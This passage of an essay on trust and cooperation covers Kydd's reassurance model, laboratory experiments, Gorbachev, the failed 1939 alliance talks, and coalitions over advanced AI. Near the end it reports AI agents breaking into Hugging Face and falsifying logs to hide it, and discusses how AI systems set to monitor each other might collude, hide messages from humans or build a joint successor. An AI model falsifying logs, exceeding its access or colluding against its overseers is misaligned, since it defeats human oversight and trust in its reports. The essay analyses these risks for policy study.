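When trust (*t*) is 1/3, *z* must be between 0.40 and 0.67. The upper limit disappears once *t* reaches 2/3, because a trustworthy player will then cooperate anyway. A suitable value of *z* exists at every level of trust above zero. Kydd explains that both kinds of player lose equally when exploited, but an untrustworthy player who cooperates also gives up the gain from exploiting the other. The trustworthy player is therefore always a little more willing to take the risk.

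He concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first. That is true in the model, but the range of concessions that work becomes very narrow when trust is low. At a trust of 0.1, the concession *z* has to lie between 0.105 and 0.118, and no diplomat can choose a concession that precisely.

Staged exchange also starts small, but rivals trade in instalments so that even a known cheat can't gain much, whereas they use a costly signal to find out whether a partner is a cheat.

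### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd tests his theory on the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and soon made generous-sounding offers, including a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Western governments could dismiss such plans as propaganda, because a government risks little by making an offer that nobody expects the other side to accept.

Gorbachev's concessions of 1987 and 1988 were harder to dismiss. In December 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and both had to admit inspectors. In 1988 he began withdrawing the Soviet army from Afghanistan. That December he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything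 in return, and would remove 10,000 tanks from Europe.

In Kydd's view, these acts changed Western minds because an expansionist Soviet government would not have wanted to perform them. Margaret Thatcher said in November 1988 that the Cold War was over. But in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. The new administration spent months reviewing its policy. Sceptics could point out that the Soviet bloc would still have more tanks in Europe than NATO after the cuts.

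They also had a better argument, which political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth later developed in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2001). The Soviet economy was stagnating and could no longer support such a large military effort. A hostile but rational Soviet leader might therefore have cut back too, to save money and let the economy recover. If so, an exploiter would have given up less by making the concessions than it seemed.

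Suppose an American official in 1987 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Gorbachev is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy leader would have an 80 per cent chance of making these concessions. If a hostile leader would have had only a 10 per cent chance of making them, the official's trust should rise to 77 per cent. If economic trouble raised that chance to 40 per cent, the official's trust should rise to only 46 per cent, which is still below 2/3.

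The tank withdrawals mattered even if Gorbachev's motives were bad, because they made a surprise attack on Western Europe harder. In Kydd's terms, they reduced what the West stood to lose by trusting him, so it needed less trust. Stronger evidence about his motives came in 1989, when he let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army. A leader who only wanted a rest so that he could defend that territory later was unlikely to give it up.

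### What players do in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer secretly assigned each player to be trustworthy or an exploiter and told both players the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Each pair then played a game of two rounds, and players changed partners for each new game. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players guessed each other's type and earned money for a correct guess.

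As Kydd predicted, cooperation in the first round was a better sign of trustworthiness when the round was worth more. Fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy when it was worth least, compared with nearly 85 per cent when it was worth most. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been worth a middling amount.

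But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. With trust at 2/3, the rate peaked at 54 per cent, although the payoffs made cooperation so attractive that the model predicts 100 per cent. With trust at 1/3, between 60 and 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even when the first round was of medium size. These results contradict Kydd's claim that initial distrust need not matter.

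Some players were too pessimistic. Trustworthy players refused to cooperate in the first round 43 per cent of the time in situations where they should have cooperated. With trust at 2/3 and *z* at 0.6, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Where first-round cooperation should have been a clear signal, trustworthy players who refused to cooperate also learned less about their partners, guessing their type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

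Yoder and Haynes relate this to offensive realism, the theory that states must assume the worst about each other because they can never be sure of each other's intentions. They think the theory is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. Officials who have studied a rival for years might read its signals better than the students, who were anonymous and could not talk, but they might also be more practiced at explaining those signals away.

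Other experiments have let players communicate. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues used an assurance game in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did. Without messages, players mostly made the safe choice. When both could send a nonbinding message about what they planned to do, they nearly always cooperated. They cooperated less reliably when only one player could send a message.

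A player in that game who planned to play safe had no reason to lie, because the other player's choice didn't affect his payoff. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, changed the payoffs so that every player wanted the other to cooperate, whatever he planned to do himself. Messages then helped less, as Aumann had expected. Rivals are usually in this second kind of game, since a king who keeps his army at home still wants his neighbour to send one.

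In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2002) gave some players a message from their partner and showed others what the partner had done in the previous round with someone else. Each made cooperation more common than in games with neither, and which worked better depended on the game. A record of past conduct should be most useful where a partner has a reason to lie. But it can preserve distrust, because a player who defected out of fear leaves the same record as one who defected out of greed.

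### Britain, France and the Soviet Union in 1939

In the spring and summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to form an alliance against Germany. They had a strong reason. *Fiasco* (Carley, 2020) reports that the Red Army could mobilize 100 divisions at once, while Britain could send two to France in the first weeks of a war.

Each government distrusted the others. On 26 March the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that he felt "the most profound distrust of Russia". He doubted its motives, fearing that Moscow wanted to set the other powers against each other. According to the fuller text in Presidential Library's *1939*, he also doubted its ability to keep up an effective offensive.

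Soviet leaders had a similar fear about the West. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to give Germany part of Czechoslovakia without inviting the Soviet Union to the talks. Chamberlain flew to meet Hitler three times that month (Photiadou 2021, *Article Review 1052*). The Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, suspected that Chamberlain would be pleased to see Germany expand eastwards. In March 1939 Stalin publicly warned that his country would not be drawn into war for other countries' benefit.

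The talks began badly. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain proposed a joint declaration with France, Poland and the Soviet Union, promising to consult each other if another country was threatened. France and the Soviet Union agreed, but Poland refused on 24 March. Britain waited five days to tell the Soviet ambassador, Ivan Maisky, about the refusal. On 31 March, two hours before Chamberlain promised to defend Poland, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, showed Maisky the text and asked whether Chamberlain could say that the Soviet government approved.

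In mid-April Britain asked the Soviet Union for a unilateral promise to help Poland and Romania. On 17 April Litvinov proposed an alliance instead. The three powers would defend each other for five to ten years, help all the countries along the Soviet border between the Baltic and the Black Sea, start military talks quickly, and make no separate peace. Alexander Cadogan, the most senior official at the British Foreign Office, called the offer "extremely inconvenient". Twelve days later Halifax told Maisky that an answer would take at least another week.

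Laurence Collier, another Foreign Office official, thought that Britain seemed to want Russian help while leaving itself free to let Germany expand at Russia's expense, and that the Russians were bound to suspect this. He wanted to promise them that Britain would not leave them to face Germany alone. The French foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, was more willing to make a deal, but Litvinov called his first draft insulting. Under it, the Soviet Union would have had to help France and Britain in a war over Eastern Europe without being able to count on the same help from them.

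Stalin replaced Litvinov with Vyacheslav Molotov in early May. By then Chamberlain was under pressure from the public, Parliament and most of his own ministers. According to Spartacus Educational's *Nazi-Soviet Pact*, he conceded on 24 May that he could no longer resist an agreement, though he wanted to present it as part of the League of Nations.

The talks then stalled over the Baltic states. Moscow wanted the alliance to cover "indirect aggression", such as a pro-German change of government in Latvia or Estonia. Britain feared that this would give the Red Army an excuse to enter those countries whenever it liked. Hucker argues in *Public Opinion, the Press, and the Failed Anglo-Franco-Soviet Negotiations of 1939* that the Soviet government read the Western newspapers, decided that public opinion would force London and Paris to give way, and increased its demands. Instead, opinion began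 to turn against Moscow in mid-June.

### The question of passage through Poland

The British and French military missions left for the Soviet Union on 5 August on a slow passenger ship and reached Moscow on 11 August. Admiral Reginald Drax, who led the British mission, had brought no written authority to sign anything, and London had told him to go slowly until the political talks were finished. The French general, Joseph Doumenc, had instructions to bring back an agreement but little to offer in return.

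On 14 August the Soviet defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, asked whether Poland and Romania would let the Red Army cross their territory to fight Germany. This was the most important question because the Soviet Union had no border with Germany. Drax and Doumenc could not answer for either country. The next day the Soviet side said it was prepared to use 120 infantry divisions, among other forces. These were of limited use to the alliance if they had to wait at the Polish frontier until the German army had beaten Poland.

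Poland refused to let Soviet troops in. It had fought a war against Soviet Russia in 1919–20 and ruled land in the east that Moscow might want back. Its leaders believed the Red Army would never leave once it entered. They also hoped the British and French promises would deter Hitler, and thought accepting Soviet troops would only provoke him. France pressed them to agree and on 21 August told Doumenc to accept passage anyway, but Voroshilov wanted the Poles to give their consent themselves.

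By then Stalin had another offer from Hitler, who meant to attack Poland within days and needed to know that the Soviet Union would stay out. On 23 August the two governments signed a non-aggression pact in Moscow, with a secret agreement that put eastern Poland, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and part of Romania in the Soviet sphere. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and the Red Army entered from the east on 17 September.

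### Distrust or conflicting interests

Distrust explains much of this failure. Each side treated the other's caution as evidence of bad faith and became more cautious itself. The arrival of the British mission also could not show Stalin that Britain meant to fight, because a government that only wanted to frighten Hitler into another bargain could have sent the same mission on the same ship. Carley mainly blames the British and thinks the Soviet offer was serious. He quotes the historian Stephen Kotkin, who says that anyone who denies Stalin wanted an alliance has to explain why he offered one in writing.

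Hucker describes a different explanation by the historian P. M. H. Bell. In Bell's view, nobody needs to take the blame, because the two sides' interests conflicted. Moscow demanded control over Eastern Europe in return for cooperating, and this was always more than the West, and London in particular, would concede. Hucker thinks Britain and France came close to conceding it.

We can compare the two explanations by imagining that each government could have read the others' minds. If distrust was the only obstacle, they would have signed. Stalin would have seen that most British ministers wanted an alliance by late May, but also that Chamberlain still hoped to make peace with Germany and that Britain planned to do little fighting on land. The British and the Poles would probably have seen that Stalin wanted the Baltic states and eastern Poland. He took the Polish territory in September 1939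 and annexed the Baltic states in 1940. Better information might have made the talks fail sooner.

The two explanations also work together. Suppose an alliance was worth 4 to Stalin if Britain and France honoured it and 0 if they left him to fight alone. If he could get 2 by staying out without a deal, an alliance made sense only if he thought there was at least an even chance that they would fight. A German offer worth 3 would raise the required chance to 75 per cent, and one worth 3.5 would raise it to 88 per cent. If Hitler's offer was worth more than 4, Stalin would do better to accept it even if he was certain that Britain and France would fight.

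In April 1939, before Hitler had offered Stalin territory, distrust was probably the main obstacle. Britain could have quickly accepted Litvinov's plan in principle, at little risk, to test whether the proposal was sincere. But the plan did not settle whether Soviet troops could cross Poland, and Poland might have refused in May as firmly as it did in August. By late August, the conflict of interests was much harder to overcome because Hitler could give Stalin land and keep him out of the war for the time being, while the West had no land to offer and needed him to fight.

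Stalin signed the 1939 pact with Germany partly because he distrusted France and Britain. He doubted that they would attack Germany if it turned on him, and their failure to do much for Poland that September suggests that his doubt was reasonable. He also expected Germany and the Western powers to exhaust each other, which made the pact more attractive.

### When distrust is a mistake

Distrust is correct when the evidence suggests that cooperation is less likely than an actor needs it to be. It can be correct even if the partner would have cooperated, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down. The Poles had good reason to fear the Red Army, and in 1940 the Soviet secret police murdered about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them officers. But this did not necessarily make the Poles right to refuse Soviet troops passage, because how much trust they needed also depended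 on what would happen without Soviet help. They were too hopeful about how long Poland could hold out against Germany.

People can therefore go wrong by thinking only about betrayal. A king who considers the worst his neighbour could do, but not the worst the invader could do, will demand too much trust before he marches. In the second case in the first table, even a king who is only 40 per cent sure of his neighbour should march, though in the third case the fear of betrayal does justify caution.

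Another mistake is to treat fear as hostility. In the example of the two governments, every government ends up building the weapon, so the chance that a rival who has built it is hostile is still 5 per cent. In the version where the chain stops, only hostile governments build the weapon, so building it proves that a rival is hostile. Before drawing conclusions from a rival's behaviour, a government has to ask what a frightened but peaceful rival would have done.

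In the models that *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys, public misperceptions end in cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. A government that knows its rival acted on a false alarm can make allowances for it, but if only the rival knows about the alarm, its response looks like an unprovoked attack.

Trusting too much is also a mistake, as Britain found after its naval agreement with Hitler. Stalin made both mistakes at once, trusting Britain too little and Germany too much. In April 1941 Churchill warned him that German troops were moving east. Stalin suspected that the British were trying to drag him into their war, and he kept delivering supplies to Germany until it invaded in June.

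## Coalitions over advanced AI

Since 2025, political opponents, rival governments and competing companies have tried to cooperate against the dangers of advanced AI. They have produced thousands of signatures, a diplomatic dialogue and several public promises, but hardly anything that would stop a participant from backing out.

### The campaign against superintelligence

The broadest of these coalitions formed around the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports its development.

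Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the warlord model, also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people soon joined them, and the count later passed 71,000.

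Supporters of the call to prohibit superintelligence had different reasons. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about companies that groom children and sell advertisements. If researchers showed that superintelligence was safe, Russell would presumably accept it, but Moore might not.

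The statement leaves that quarrel for later, along with the question of who would build superintelligence once the ban ended. The signatories are therefore a myopic coalition, though a fairly safe one to join. Unlike arming a rival, a ban would leave Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, about as powerful relative to each other as before.

Signing is also easy for most people and commits them to nothing. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) recalls that Elon Musk signed the institute's 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. He then founded his own AI laboratory. Still, signatures can be useful in an assurance game, where people who want to act may only be waiting to learn that others do too. The institute says it wanted to create common knowledge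 of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

In March 2026 a similar group asked for much more. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, which the coalition drafted at several workshops and ratified in New Orleans, according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). One principle repeats the October demand almost word for word. Others would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. By November 2026 the signatories included Bannon, Rice, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, about 900 other people and 313 organizations, from the Congress of Christian Leaders to Progressive Democrats of America.

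Some signatories want even more. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, attached its own statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles. The institute wants stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research, and it rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The statement does not mention superintelligence. A business-friendly conservative who wants a ban might well oppose most of these positions.

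Each extra principle can put off some supporters but attract others. A teachers' union has more reason to join a campaign that protects children than one concerned only with superintelligence. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters that accompanies the declaration, 73 per cent wanted to protect children from manipulative AI, and 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe. The second figure suggests that the ban can be popular without the other causes, although supporting a ban in a poll takes much less effort than campaigning for one.

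So far, the coalition has achieved little on superintelligence beyond publicity. The Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. The coalition got a real result on one of its other causes when Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harms from AI companion apps. Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* judged that the October statement would have limited practical effect without government backing. Prominent people in the White House and Silicon Valley have instead attacked the institute's work, saying it would slow innovation and help China.

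### Which causes to combine

Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep a ban on superintelligence separate from every other cause. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that people can't work only with those who agree with them on everything, because too many countries have to coordinate and too many factions are divided even internally. Their advice fits the October statement better than the March declaration.

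Matthew Barnett is more wary of allies. In December 2022, artists were protesting against AI-generated images, and some people worried about human extinction wanted to support them because tighter copyright law might slow AI down. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett (2022) replied that a government chooses what kind of AI to slow as well as how much to slow it. Developers need computing power, data and better algorithms. A rule that restricts one of these leaves the others free to advance, and it affects what sort of AI developers build.

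Barnett imagined a law that let companies train AI only on material in the public domain. The resulting AI might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and researchers might lose data they needed to make AI safe. A badly targeted law could also be hard to replace later. Barnett had no objection to telling the artists, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason," but he opposed helping them pass their laws simply because any delay was better than nothing.

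Several readers thought he had exaggerated the danger. Jsevillamol doubted that the data most useful for safety was public, and thought that labelling AI-generated content might help slightly. scasper pointed out that a law which hinders safety research can still be worth having if it hinders risky research more. c.trout said that artists were asking for consent or payment, a much weaker demand than limiting AI to the public domain. Chris_Leong, by contrast, worried that copyright law would hold back responsible Western projects but not less responsible ones elsewhere.

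*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* makes an important exception for the case where very powerful AI is less than five years away. Barnett thought it would then be "desperate, but sensible" to help vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed rules, because no better chance might come. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when such AI will arrive. Someone who now expects it by 2030 can accept his whole argument and still support the artists.

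A bolder argument for a wide coalition is that people who worry about biased or intrusive AI today and people who worry about extinction have the same opponent, a handful of firms that take risks with everyone else's lives and answer to nobody. On this view, both groups would benefit from slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny, whether current systems are crude or close to superintelligence. They could work together through the courts, liability law and controls on computing power. As a possible precedent, a fairly small coalition held up the development of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) for about a decade.

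But people with the same opponent may need different remedies. An audit that catches a biased hiring program doesn't stop a laboratory from building superintelligence. A government could curb the laboratories' private power by taking them over, and then race even harder to build superintelligence itself. Large coalitions can also discourage honesty, because members stop mentioning ideas that their allies find strange. Members may still learn from those allies, so this drawback isn't decisive.

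Campaigners were still having this argument in 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the group Humans First, says that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the law. He expects protests about jobs, surveillance and children to draw the crowds. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that the movement will become an "omnicause" and that legislators will drop extinction from its list of demands as they bargain.

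Polling supports both of them. In one poll, extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, so a campaign about extinction alone may stay small. For the same reason, legislators would find preventing extinction the easiest demand to give up. The Florida agreement follows the pattern Leicht fears, although a single case proves little. People who join a wider campaign mainly to prevent extinction could protect themselves by deciding in advance which bills they will refuse to support without a ban or a serious step towards one.

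### Whether the race with China is an assurance game

A campaign in one country can't bind another, and opponents of a ban often say that China would go ahead anyway. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman answer them in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from around the start of 2025. Its title refers to proposals for a crash American programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

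Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know it. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating. A country that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack first. Haste would make the builders more likely to lose control of the system. Even if they kept control, a few people in the winning country would hold enough power to threaten its democracy. So each country should prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, as long as it believes the other will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game.

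An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose each government values its own victory at 1, its rival's victory at 0.1, a catastrophe at 0 and a lasting peace in which neither builds superintelligence at 0.7. If both race, they have a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, in which case each is equally likely to win. A race is then worth 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22 to each government. The table gives results for different chances that a country racing alone would succeed without causing a catastrophe.

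| Chance that a lone racer succeeds | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 65% | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.22 | No amount is enough |

In the first two rows, the governments are in an assurance game. In the last row, each would rather race whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The rows differ only in how confident the governments are that a careful country, racing alone, could avoid a war and keep control of the AI it built.

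The weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore its assumption about what leaders believe. They may be right that winning is very dangerous, but a president who thinks his own engineers can manage the danger will not act as if he were in an assurance game. Even a government that has been persuaded of the danger has to believe that the other has been persuaded too. Verification is also difficult, because a country that secretly built superintelligence and gained a decisive advantage would have no punishment to fear afterwards, so inspectors would have to catch it early.

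American policy suggests that Washington is not yet persuaded to form a coalition with China over AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither side sees much reason to settle when both think they can win. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead.

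### What the two governments can safely share

Rivals who won't agree to stop might still work together on safety, if they can do so without helping each other compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers whether joint work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

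They found two areas that looked suitable: verification, meaning ways to check that a developer is keeping to an agreement, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling a dangerous model. Two governments can agree on how to report an accident without revealing how their best systems work, much as Washington and Moscow ran their hotline without giving away their secret codes. Joint testing for dangerous abilities is riskier, because testers who learn how to draw out an AI's hacking skills also learn how to use them.

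Verification deserves priority because it could make larger agreements possible. In the second row of the table, a government needs to be 76 per cent sure that its rival is holding back. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to become that sure without a reliable way to check.

The two governments have started with smaller steps. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed. Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that he particularly wanted to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", a danger that neither government has to blame on the other.

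Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would be held by November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the talks an AI dialogue.

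The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could assure the other, after an incident like this between them, that it was not a deliberate attack.

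A phone call may not be enough, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the other side had noticed anything, because an attacker who sent one would lose the advantage of surprise. Records that the victim's engineers could check would also help.

Most details remain open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government must first make its companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both leaders to learn quickly of any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

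Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from an account that writes about Chinese policy, proposes a similar agenda. China and the United States would define a major risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents, decide what happens to a government that fails to report one, and give more countries a voice. A penalty for failing to report would be the most important of these, and probably the hardest to agree on.

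On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange would fall under shared protocols, an area that Bucknall and colleagues considered suitable. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wants the talks to go further and cover what developers must do before they release a system (Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

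According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two governments set the next meeting for 27 November, three days after Abiri's article appeared. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. Cooperation on that basis might not last if China caught up.

### What the laboratories have promised

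AI companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. A company that slows down alone may simply lose its customers to a less careful competitor. In the model of racing teams described earlier, this pressure led developers to take fewer precautions even when they all feared the same disaster.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

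Musk's post did not commit his company to anything. Altman's pledge is more useful, because outsiders can see whether evaluators have arrived and whether the company lets them publish what they find. The evaluators would mainly check precautions, which is safer than telling each company how far its rivals have got. But evaluators who can only observe do not slow anyone down, and either company can send them away. The companies would have to give up the most in the second step, which Amodei and Altman have so far agreed to only in principle.

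Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A player in an assurance game behaves the same way when it doubts that the others will cooperate. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

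On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Some companies have gone beyond promises. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in spring 2026 to stop hackers from exploiting it. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. Both decisions presumably cost money, but a company worried only about lawsuits and its reputation might have made them too. They are therefore weak evidence that either company would hold back for the sake of an agreement with its rivals.

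To bind each other, the companies would need penalties they could not waive themselves, such as fines set by law or large deposits held by a third party. They would probably need a government's help anyway, because competition law often forbids rival firms from agreeing on how fast to develop a product.

### Whether AI systems could unite against people

Rivals can also unite against people who want to keep them apart. Some people have suggested controlling superintelligent systems by setting them against each other. A system could supervise another with different goals and report any plot, since it would have no loyalty to its rival.

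Critics of this plan argue that the systems might bargain more easily with each other than with people. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do. They might inspect each other's code, or hide messages in ordinary text so that no human could detect them. They could even build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of all their goals, and hand their resources over to it.

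The critics compare humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they share a history and meet far more often than they meet the tribe. Each soon learns of the tribe's schemes, and the two powers eventually make a deal at its expense.

A common reply is that real colonial powers fought each other constantly and often recruited local allies. The critics then ask how often those allies ended up better off. Outcomes varied widely. In North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, perhaps partly because of which Europeans each sided with. Some systems might also share enough human values to take people's side. Another objection, from engineering, is that a system given one narrow task at a time, with no memory of the last one, has little opportunity to plot.

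The warlord model helps show where the disagreement lies. If two AI systems have 10 units of power each and humanity has 3, the systems can safely remove humanity, because neither could remove the other afterwards. If one system has only 8 units, it should refuse to help, because the system with 10 would remove it next. Humanity then survives because the weaker system needs it.

That protection depends on the two systems being unable to make binding promises to each other. If they could build a joint successor that neither could corrupt, the weaker one would no longer have to fear the aftermath and would lose its reason to protect people. The argument therefore depends largely on whether AI systems could solve the commitment problem for each other while leaving humans out.

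Nobody has observed superintelligent systems with different goals, so whether they would cooperate remains a matter of argument. The Hugging Face break-in shows that large numbers of AI agents can take part in the same attack, but those agents ran on one company's models and belonged to the same exercise. A better test would give systems from different developers conflicting goals and a chance to benefit by reporting each other, then measure how often they did. Even then, more capable systems might behave differently.
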